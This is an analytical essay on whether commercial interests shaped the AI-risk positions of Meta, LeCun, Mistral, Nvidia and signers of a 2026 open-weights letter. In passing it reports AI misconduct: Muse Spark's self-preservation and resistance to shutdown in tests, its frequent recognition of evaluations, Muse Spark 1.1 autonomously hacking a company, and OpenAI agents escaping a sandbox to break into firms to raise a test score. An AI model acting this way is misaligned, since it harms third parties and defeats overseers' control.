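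The evidence for this is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta's staff tested the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to solve laboratory problems, and its performance on steps that usually stop people from making a weapon. They could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, so they rated it "high risk" in that area. They lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after Meta added three kinds of safeguards. The model refused dangerous requests, other systems detected users who kept making them, and Meta monitored possible attackers over longer periods.

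Rating the model "high risk" before safeguards was largely an admission against Meta's own interest, although it also gave the company a respectable reason for a decision that suited its business. It does not mean that anyone had shown the model could produce a weapon.

The same report contains some evidence against that reason. Meta also ran the tests on weapon-making steps on three unnamed open-weights models. One of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, above Muse Spark's 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on the practical side of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. If these scores are a fair guide, a criminal could already have downloaded a model about as helpful as Muse Spark, and releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added fairly little risk. Meta could have used this to argue for release, as defenders of open weights usually do.

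### Open again after four months

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a third letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He complained that talk from people developing AI was "so filled with doom", and wrote that the most dangerous scenario for control over AI would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Meta would resume releasing some open models. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

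Zuckerberg listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta wanted to address, and he proposed giving the government early access to unfinished models. He mainly argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to repair their own systems and all systems would become more secure.

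This is plausible for software, where a defender can install a fix overnight. It works much less well for disease, because a new vaccine takes months to test and distribute. Zuckerberg seems to have recognised the difference. On biology he asked for humility and suggested controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also wanted AI laboratories to keep reducing the risk. But he observed that criminals had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so, and wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. A month earlier, Meta (2026) had reported that it could not rule out "high risk" for Muse Spark 1.1 without protections, this time in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology.

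He was least convincing on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want. He reasoned that billions of people would adopt personal AI agents only if they trusted them, so alignment to people's interests would be solved once billions were using and scrutinising them. Wide use shows that people trust a product, but their trust may be misplaced. Muse Spark was also difficult to scrutinise. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined.

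Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release, and a full evaluation report would follow. Only one of the three kinds of safeguard that had lowered Muse Spark's rating in April, the model's refusals, carries over to a downloaded copy, and users can often remove it with further training.

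### The order of events

| Date | Meta's models | Meta's statements about risk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Opens Llama 3.1 | Open models should be safer than closed ones |
| February 2025 | Still favours open release | First framework covers biological and chemical weapons |
| June and July 2025 | Starts a new laboratory, which reportedly discusses a closed model | "Novel safety concerns" call for care |
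| April 2026 | Keeps Muse Spark closed | High risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards |
| August 2026 | Opens the small Muse Glimmer and promises Muse Spark 1.2 | Centralisation is more worrying than the specific risks |
| October 2026 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed and opens Muse Spark 1.2 | Extra safety training makes open release acceptable |

Zuckerberg voiced a general concern about dangerous models in April 2024, and Meta wrote it into a framework ten months later. Its commercial position changed after that. By the time Zuckerberg warned of "novel safety concerns", Meta had a disappointing open model, an expensive new laboratory and, if The New York Times was right, some interest in closing its models. The specific finding about Muse Spark came last, so it cannot have prompted the discussions of July 2025, though it may have settled the matter once the model existed.

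The reopening in 2026 is better evidence about motives than the closure. If biological risk was the main reason for closing Muse Spark in April, something about that risk should have improved before Meta promised in August to open a successor. Meta's published ratings had instead become worse, while its commercial ability to give a model away had improved. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August, five days before promising to open it (Patience 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). By the time it released the weights in October, it had also launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It released a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, three days before the weights and kept it closed. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and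 performance reasons (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Zuckerberg had written in August that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 and released its weights 71 days later.

Meta also needed the money more than in 2024. Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $31.08 billion, more than half its advertising revenue of $59.36 billion, and left only $784 million of free cash flow, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers. PPC Land also found that Zuckerberg never mentioned advertising in his 6,500-word August letter. By then, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, Meta had begun to favour models that it could "keep proprietary and charge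 users for".

A more charitable explanation for the reopening is that the marginal risk of another open model may have fallen, even though its absolute risk had not. By October, Chinese companies had released so many strong open models that more than twenty would have been better than any open Western model if not for Muse Spark Open and one other new American model (Lambert 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Some of the strongest came out that summer, after Meta had closed Muse Spark. This argument is respectable, but Zuckerberg did not apply it to biological weapons. He used the foreign competition mainly to argue against rules that might delay American releases "even by a month".

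Both explanations may be partly true. Meta's concern about biological risk was probably sincere, since its staff kept testing for that risk and publishing unwelcome results. But the concern did not determine which models Meta opened. Every release from April to October 2026 fits a simpler rule, which is that Meta opens models it no longer needs to sell as its best.

### LeCun before, at and after Meta

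LeCun, one of the inventors of the neural networks that most modern AI uses, was a professor at New York University when he joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013. His well-known earlier work is technical and does not discuss whether AI could threaten humanity, a question that few machine-learning researchers then took up in public. There is therefore too little evidence from before he joined to tell whether his views changed when he gained a commercial interest in AI.

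Yann LeCun's statements at Meta were consistent from 2015 to 2024. In 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that most people who worried about a superintelligent machine removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" for Scientific American. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". That November he signed the letter to President Biden that falsely claimed the "black box" problem in AI had been resolved, and in October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that warnings of an existential threat were "complete B.S."

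LeCun's views suited Meta while it was releasing open models and opposing SB 1047. They became awkward in 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight and spent billions on language models to reach it. LeCun kept saying that these models would never reach it. In a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, just after he left, he called them a dead end for superintelligence and said that people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so publicly. An employee who adopted his employer's line would have changed his mind in 2025. Selection explains LeCun's record better than motivated reasoning does, because Meta had hired a man who already thought for himself, and his opinions happened to be useful to it for some years.

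LeCun now has a different stake. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world works. AMI gains if customers and investors believe that language models have reached a limit. But LeCun argued for this kind of system in a 2022 paper, more than three years before he founded the company. He also has less reason than before to call language models harmless, because AMI promotes its approach as more controllable and safe, and fear of existing models would help sell an alternative.

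### Why he thought language models could not be dangerous

LeCun's case has three parts, and they have fared differently.

One is about errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of error, the model produces 1,000 tokens without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that such models could not carry out long plans.

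The formula holds only if the model never notices a mistake. If it corrects 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.001% and the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens rises to about 90%. Developers have since trained models to check their work, run the programs they write, and try again when something fails. Meta now advertises Muse Spark Open for "long-horizon tasks", and its staff used the model to fix faults in a real iPhone app, add features to it and build the finished program. This part of LeCun's argument has failed as a prediction of what language models would be able to do.

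LeCun and Zador also wrote that humans want to dominate each other because evolution gave them a survival instinct. They argued that machines, which did not evolve, would have no such instinct unless somebody built it in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that a machine needs no survival instinct to avoid being switched off. If it has any goal, even fetching coffee, it has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

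Meta's own safety staff later found evidence for Russell's side. In controlled tests, Muse Spark showed some tendency towards "self-preservation and resistance to discontinuation", although nobody had tried to give it one. It scored 47.7 on a test of harmful behaviour by agents, where a lower score is safer, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The zero scores give LeCun some support, since he had always said that engineers could design such behaviour out. However, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

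LeCun also often says that language models know less about the physical world than a house cat. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. By his estimate, that is about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. He may be right that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, although much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn well.

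But a system does not need to understand the physical world to do damage on a computer network. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked another company. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called it "an autonomous attack" on a real-world target. Meta had loosened the model's safeguards for the evaluation, and the model was not trying to take over anything, but it was still a language model acting autonomously and dangerously. LeCun had spent twelve years at Meta saying that this was not a serious prospect. In April Meta had seen a "substantial gap" between the original Muse Spark's hacking abilities and the level that would worry the company.

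LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, and has never said otherwise. He thinks they will do so using designs like his own, with guardrails built in. His reassurance about the long run therefore depends on technology that does not exist yet, and his reassurance about language models has already proved wrong in at least one respect. Neither fact suggests he was insincere.

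### Mistral and the European AI Act

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta. The European Union was already well advanced with its AI Act, which the European Commission had designed in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of the general-purpose models on which AI products are built.

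Mistral lobbied against those duties. Mensch wrote in November 2023 that the Act should remain a product safety law. He compared a model to the programming language C, arguing that governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. He also argued that companies building products on a model would in any case demand a safe one, so developers would compete to provide it. A few days later, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

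The economic part of Mensch's argument is reasonable for ordinary products, because a bank will not buy a chatbot that insults its customers. It does not apply to a criminal who downloads a model and does not want a safe one. The comparison with C also leaves out what worried legislators, which is that a capable model, unlike C, can suggest an attack and write the code for it.

Mensch has openly dismissed the largest risks. He told The New York Times in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was about creating God, and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in A.G.I." The next month he told a committee of the French Senate that developers always control what such software will do. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar claim to American and British lawmakers, and both claims were equally wrong. The firm had led a €385 million investment in Mistral five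 months before Mensch spoke to the committee, but no evidence has appeared that it suggested the claim to him.

The danger Mensch did take seriously was that a few American companies would shape what Europeans read and think. Zuckerberg, too, worried most about concentrated control of AI. The danger is real, and many people without a commercial stake also fear it, but it is the only AI risk for which each man's company sells the remedy.

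Mensch has had a stake in Mistral for almost as long as he has been a public figure, so his record cannot show whether his views changed when he acquired it. Mistral's business did change. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the text of the Act, the company launched its best model without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's open alternative to American technology companies. But Mensch did not start to favour regulation once he had a closed model to protect. In June 2025 he told The Times that people becoming lazy was a greater danger than AI outsmarting them. The next month he joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. His opposition to regulation has been steadier than his commitment to openness, as one would expect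 given that Mistral gains from light regulation whether or not its models are open.

### Cédric O's shares

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022. France held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, where national governments negotiate laws, during his last weeks in office. In those weeks it circulated a draft of the AI Act that placed some duties on general-purpose systems. The draft was a compromise among governments, so it does not show what he personally believed.

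A year later he was an adviser to Mistral and one of its first shareholders. He helped promote an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's version of the Act would damage the continent's competitiveness. In September 2023 the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, along with Mensch and LeCun.

According to press reports that December, O had paid €176.10 for 17,610 shares, and the investment led by a16z had made them worth about €23 million, roughly 130,000 times what he paid. Founders and early advisers normally buy shares at a nominal price before a company is worth anything, so the ratio is less scandalous than it sounds. The €23 million is more relevant, because this paper value could fall sharply if European law made Mistral's models hard to sell.

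O denied any conflict of interest. He said that he had followed the rules of France's transparency authority, which had told him not to lobby his former colleagues in government for three years. Nobody has proved that he broke those rules, but following them did not remove his stake in Mistral. His seat on a government committee let him advise ministers without formally lobbying them, at a time when France was arguing for the position Mistral wanted.

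At most, the record shows that his ideas about European industry stayed the same while his financial interest in them grew by several million euros. His opposition to the Parliament's text can look like a change of view that followed his stake, because in office he was known for wanting to rein in large technology companies. But he had wanted to restrain American giants in order to help European firms, and he gave the same reason for opposing the text. ChatGPT had also changed the regulatory question between his two jobs.

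### What the Act exempts

The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave Mistral part of what it wanted. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from this if a model's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

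The exemption ends if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1-405B took nearly four times as many. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. The Commission can fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

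Kitson described Muse Spark Open as a model that takes advantage of the exemption, but it may not qualify. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", and the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence that restricts commercial use as open source. Its size is another obstacle. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens. That amount is within the usual range for a large model. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, has criticised the European approach.

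Mistral signed the code in July 2025, the same month Mensch asked for the pause. In October 2026 it announced Large 4, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters. A model of that size may well exceed the threshold. If it does, the exemption Mistral fought for will not cover its best open model.

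## Nvidia, chip exports and the 2026 open-weights letter

Nvidia earns money whenever someone builds a data centre for AI, whether the developers who use it give their models away or keep them closed, as Meta did in April 2026. Its commercial interest has therefore been steadier than Meta's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its leader until November 2026, argued for years against limits on where it could sell its chips. He owned about 3.61% of the company when he resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October, so his share of that profit was about $2.4 billion.

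### What the export controls cost Nvidia

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military, and later tightened the rules. Fortune (2025) quoted Huang in October as saying that Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to nothing, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea.

President Trump then relaxed the policy. From January 2026 Nvidia could apply for licences to sell the H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers. The change followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

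Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Three weeks later its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why, but the US government had issued new export rules the day before.

Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Full access to China would be worth more, about $50 billion a year by Huang's August 2025 estimate, or roughly 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. The short-term loss is probably smaller, because chip factories and memory makers were already struggling to meet demand. If other customers will buy every chip Nvidia can make, a ban on sales to China affects who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter without assuming any AI chip sales to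 Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer.

Nvidia has more at stake in the long run, because Chinese companies that cannot buy its chips buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the money on catching up.

### Huang on doom and on dangerous models

In January 2026 Huang said on the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer narrative". In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was a disservice to the United States to scare people into thinking "AI is somehow a nuclear bomb". He also worried that frightening forecasts would put young people off becoming software engineers or radiologists.

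He has a point about radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and hospitals have since needed more of them. But a bad forecast about jobs is weak evidence about cyberattacks, Patel's main concern.

Patel asked whether it would threaten Americans if China had the chips to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview and run millions of copies. Anthropic had just decided not to release the model to the public. It had reported that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

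Huang answered that finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do" and that he was delighted. He expected thousands of other AI agents to watch over each powerful one, and thought the people building these monitoring agents would need open models. Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Americans, he said, do not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and said one might as well apply the same logic to memory chips or electricity.

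That is partly fair, since most AI chips do harmless work. But Patel's argument did not require chips to be as dangerous as uranium. A government can have good reason to withhold a general-purpose product if a rival is short of it and could do serious harm with more. Patel noted that the United States already restricts exports of the equipment needed to make the most advanced memory chips.

Huang acknowledged some dangers. Patel asked how it could be good for Chinese companies to find the holes in American software first, even on Nvidia hardware, and Huang replied, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." He wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. His dismissal was narrower than his remarks about doomers suggest. He argued that China could already build models capable of finding such holes, so selling it chips would add little to the danger. This marginal-risk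 argument depends on how much computing power China has.

### Better chips and ample computing power

Huang said the computing power needed to train Mythos was "abundantly available in China". When Patel later asked why Chinese companies still bought from Nvidia, Huang said, "Because our chips are better." Patel asked how both statements could be true.

In Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Shakeel Hashim told Huang to "pick one" of his arguments. Hashim argued that if Chinese chips can really compete with Nvidia's, Nvidia has no huge market to lose, and that if they cannot, selling Nvidia's chips to China will speed up Chinese AI.

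The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a country with enough older chips may still want better ones. Huang said that China has plenty of electricity and can produce older kinds of chips in bulk, so it can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied, "They use twice as many."

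A simple sum shows what this answer requires. A country's supply of AI computing, measured in Nvidia chips, is

computing = q × D + I

where D is the number of chips it makes itself, q is the performance of one of those chips relative to Nvidia's, and I is the number of Nvidia chips it imports. Suppose that China makes a million chips and q is 0.4. It then has the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia chips. If it also imports 200,000 from Nvidia, it has half as much again. The imports make no difference only if Chinese factories would otherwise have produced another 500,000 chips to fill the gap.

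Patel doubted that Chinese factories could fill the gap. Export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept them on an older process, and he cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's computing power. Huang said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips, but he gave no precise number. He also said the United States had a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else. If that is even roughly right, Chinese factories are a long way from filling the gap.

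His better argument was that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Mythos. But a country can have enough to train one dangerous model and still be far behind. Extra chips would let it train the model sooner and run more copies, and Patel thought a million automated hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

Hashim also put America's advantage in computing at about ten to one, and estimated that it gave the country a lead of about seven months. That is surprisingly short for such a large advantage and fits Huang's claim that clever algorithms can compensate for scarce hardware. Seven months can still matter a lot. Anthropic, for example, used its lead with Mythos to let American companies repair their software before anyone else had a comparable model.

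Patel eventually argued to Huang that better chips meant more computing and therefore better models. Huang first replied that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. Then he said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He had moved from arguing that the chips would make no difference to arguing that the benefits to America justified selling them. But when Patel asked him to acknowledge the potential downside, he named a different one, the loss of the Chinese market.

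Chinese buyers have said that the controls hurt them. Hashim quoted Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Buyers have a reason to complain about a ban, but admitting a shortage of computing power does not help a company attract customers or investors. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, also concluded that the controls were holding back Chinese AI, but he treated whether to keep them as a separate question.

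### Keeping developers on American hardware

Huang's case for selling to China does not depend on the risk being small. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because so many others already use it. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, they will design their models to run best on Huawei's. China also publishes more open models than any other country. Companies in India, Africa or the Middle East that adopt these models may buy Huawei's chips to run them. Huang compared this with telecommunications equipment, a market he thinks the United States lost through bad policy.

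Patel replied that AI companies switch between chips all the time. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Tesla and Apple both sold excellent products in China, but Chinese rivals still caught up. Huang said that changing chips takes a lot of work and that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. Both may be right about different customers. A rich laboratory can afford to rewrite its software, but a small company that downloads a free model will probably use whatever hardware the model runs best on.

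Patel also doubted that Huawei's chips could compete abroad while its suppliers used an old manufacturing process. Huang answered that design matters more than the process. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips performed fifty times better than Hopper, although their transistors had improved by only about 75%. His argument makes it more plausible that Huawei could catch up using an older process. It also strengthens the case for export controls, because if design matters that much, Nvidia's designs are a large part of what Chinese laboratories lack.

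In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged large companies from buying some chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. Beijing apparently wanted a domestic chip industry in any case, so American sales might only have delayed the shift to domestic chips by a few years.

Hashim accepted that there were good arguments for selling China chips no better than Huawei's best. Such sales would keep some developers on CUDA at lower risk, although by the calculation above even those chips would add to China's total. The choice between this policy and a complete ban depends on how dangerous the next few years are likely to be. Hashim mainly criticized Huang for avoiding that question.

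Huang tended to discuss chip exports as a dispute between companies. He asked why Patel wanted one layer of the AI industry to lose a market for the benefit of another, and pressed him to agree that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". But the people most at risk from a wave of cyberattacks are outside the AI industry, and Nvidia would not bear their losses.

Huang has had a stake in Nvidia since he helped to found it in 1993, so there is no earlier period to compare his views with. But the company's position shifted when he left. He resigned during a board inquiry into his relationship with another technology executive, according to Martin's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). Within a week Nvidia had ended the H200 sales and created a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair,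 Harvey Jones, told Bloomberg that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The new export rules came out the same week, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change the new leadership caused.

### Twenty-five signers and what they sell

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Huang promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

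The letter lists its signers in alphabetical order. The table groups them by their main business.

| Main business | First signers | What they could gain from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More organisations buy hardware to run models themselves |
| Cloud computing and business software | Microsoft, IBM | Customers rent computing power to run the models |
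| Developing or hosting open models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish their main product |
| Advertising | Meta | Less dependence on rivals' models |
| Software and services that use AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheaper supplies and more bargaining power |
| Comparing models | Arena | More models to compare |
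| Investing in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they own |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals | Cheaper software for its own use |
| Lobbying and non-profit work | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Support for their members or their mission |

*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) states that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This was broadly true of models they had developed themselves, though Meta's best model was closed at the time. It was less true of Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service and owned about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in 2025.

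Most of the signers either buy AI models or sell something that people need more of when models are cheap. Suppose a company has $10 to spend. A closed model costs $10 per million words, of which $3 pays for computing and the rest goes to the developer. An open model costs $4 per million words, including the same $3 for computing. The company can buy a million words from the closed model or 2.5 million from the open one, so choosing the open model raises its spending on computing from $3 to $7.50. In practice, some customers would save the difference, and smaller open models need less computing. But Shepard (2026) made the same general point about the letter, that open models could spread AI around the world and raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

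The 25 signers also represent fewer than 25 independent opinions. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Replit and Arena, and backs the American Innovators Network. Nvidia has invested in Mistral, Reflection and Perplexity, and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. But Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which also signed, were promoting open-source software years before ChatGPT appeared, so they would probably have signed regardless of their current finances.

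### Why OpenAI and Google signed and Anthropic did not

In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, published on the day of the launch, Constantin (2026) noted that the three biggest absentees were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three sell closed models, and she thought they would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. If commercial interest decided who signed, all three should have stayed away.

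Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including Amazon, SpaceX and the chip makers AMD and Intel, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had still not signed.

Google's and OpenAI's signatures are less surprising given the companies' interests. Google rents out computing power, designs its own chips, and has published a family of smaller open models, Gemma. OpenAI had released open-weights models in August 2025. Neither had to open its best model to sign. TechRadar called the letter vague enough to read in several ways, and signing it required little of them. Refusing might have annoyed software developers, who are important customers.

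OpenAI's signature was something of a change in tone. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out on the day of the launch that both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about powerful Chinese open models. But the letter was compatible with those warnings. Its signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall released weights and modified copies are hard to trace. That admission makes the letter a request for light regulation from companies that accept there is a danger, rather than a dismissal of the risk.

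Anthropic had published no open-weights models and had been warning about AI risk since it was founded. Its commercial interest and its stated beliefs both gave it reasons not to sign, so readers cannot tell from its absence which mattered more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more informative reply on 27 July.

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weights models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, and admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, and such a government could keep its model secret. He also feared that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but legitimate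 American businesses were unlikely to be the ones doing this.

He asked for three other measures: strict controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of another, often a competitor's), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that some people had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its business. The accusation fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Chinese developers sell cheap alternatives to Anthropic's models, and restrictions on chips and distillation would hold them back. Anthropic has accused several of them of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Compulsory tests could also be harder for open developers to pass, since they cannot rely on monitoring users after release.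 The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

His opposition to a ban on Chinese models went against Anthropic's commercial interest. If he had only wanted to protect sales, he could have supported the ban that officials were already considering, though that would have angered developers more. His request for compulsory tests was not obviously self-serving either, because Anthropic knew from experience the harm a regulator could do by stopping a product. Earlier that summer, government export controls had forced two of its own models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

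Amodei overstated China's dependence on American chips when he wrote that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without them. That may be true today, but Kimi K3 had just come close, and Huang had good reasons to think that better algorithms could narrow the gap further. Amodei attributed Chinese progress largely to distillation and smuggling. Both explanations are plausible, but they also support the measures he wanted.

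### Inspection, competition and single points of failure

The letter's arguments should be judged separately from its signers' interests, because several of the arguments would be just as good if a charity had made them.

The signers were right that open weights help outside researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. A developer can also let outside experts examine a closed model without publishing its weights, though the company usually chooses the experts and sets the terms. The value of outside inspection is therefore a good argument for independent access to all powerful models, but only a partial argument for publishing their weights.

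The argument from competition is the strongest of the three. A hospital or school that can choose between many models will pay less, and no supplier can easily force terms on it. Amodei agreed with much of this. But competition lowers prices and limits suppliers' power without making a dangerous model any safer. It can also make companies less careful, because each fears that a rival will release first.

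The signers also warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". Whether more models make the world safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose that there are k models and that each has an independent chance p of a serious flaw. Then

chance that all of them fail = pᵏ

chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of three models has an independent 5% chance of failing, all three fail together about once in 8,000 times, so a company that can switch between them is well protected against an outage. But a criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one model with weak safeguards. If each model has a 5% chance of having weak safeguards, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three models and about 79% with thirty. Adding models therefore makes a general breakdown less likely but misuse more likely.

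Open weights do not guarantee variety. If thousands of companies download the same model, their copies all have the same flaws, and the developer cannot fix them remotely.

A recent incident gave the signers some support. On 21 July, three days before they published the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Both companies later signed the letter. The agents had been trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, but OpenAI could at least pause its training and investigate. If the agents had been running on a published model, nobody could have paused all the copies.

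The signers argued that defenders need AI as powerful as the attackers have. This argument, like Zuckerberg's similar one, is more convincing for software than for disease. Amodei wrote that AI might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. He thought attackers were at least as likely to win as to lose, though he did not claim to know, and he wanted tests before release to settle the question. The letter does not mention biology, a serious omission in a document that presents openness as a path to safety.

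The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison. The signers called it a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft, though they accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern. The passage would help companies that train cheaper models on the outputs of expensive ones, and it has little to do with safety. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though other developers could distil their models. Amodei agreed with the signers that the government should use targeted measures, so the two sides were closer on this point than their public quarrel suggested.

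### The employees' statement

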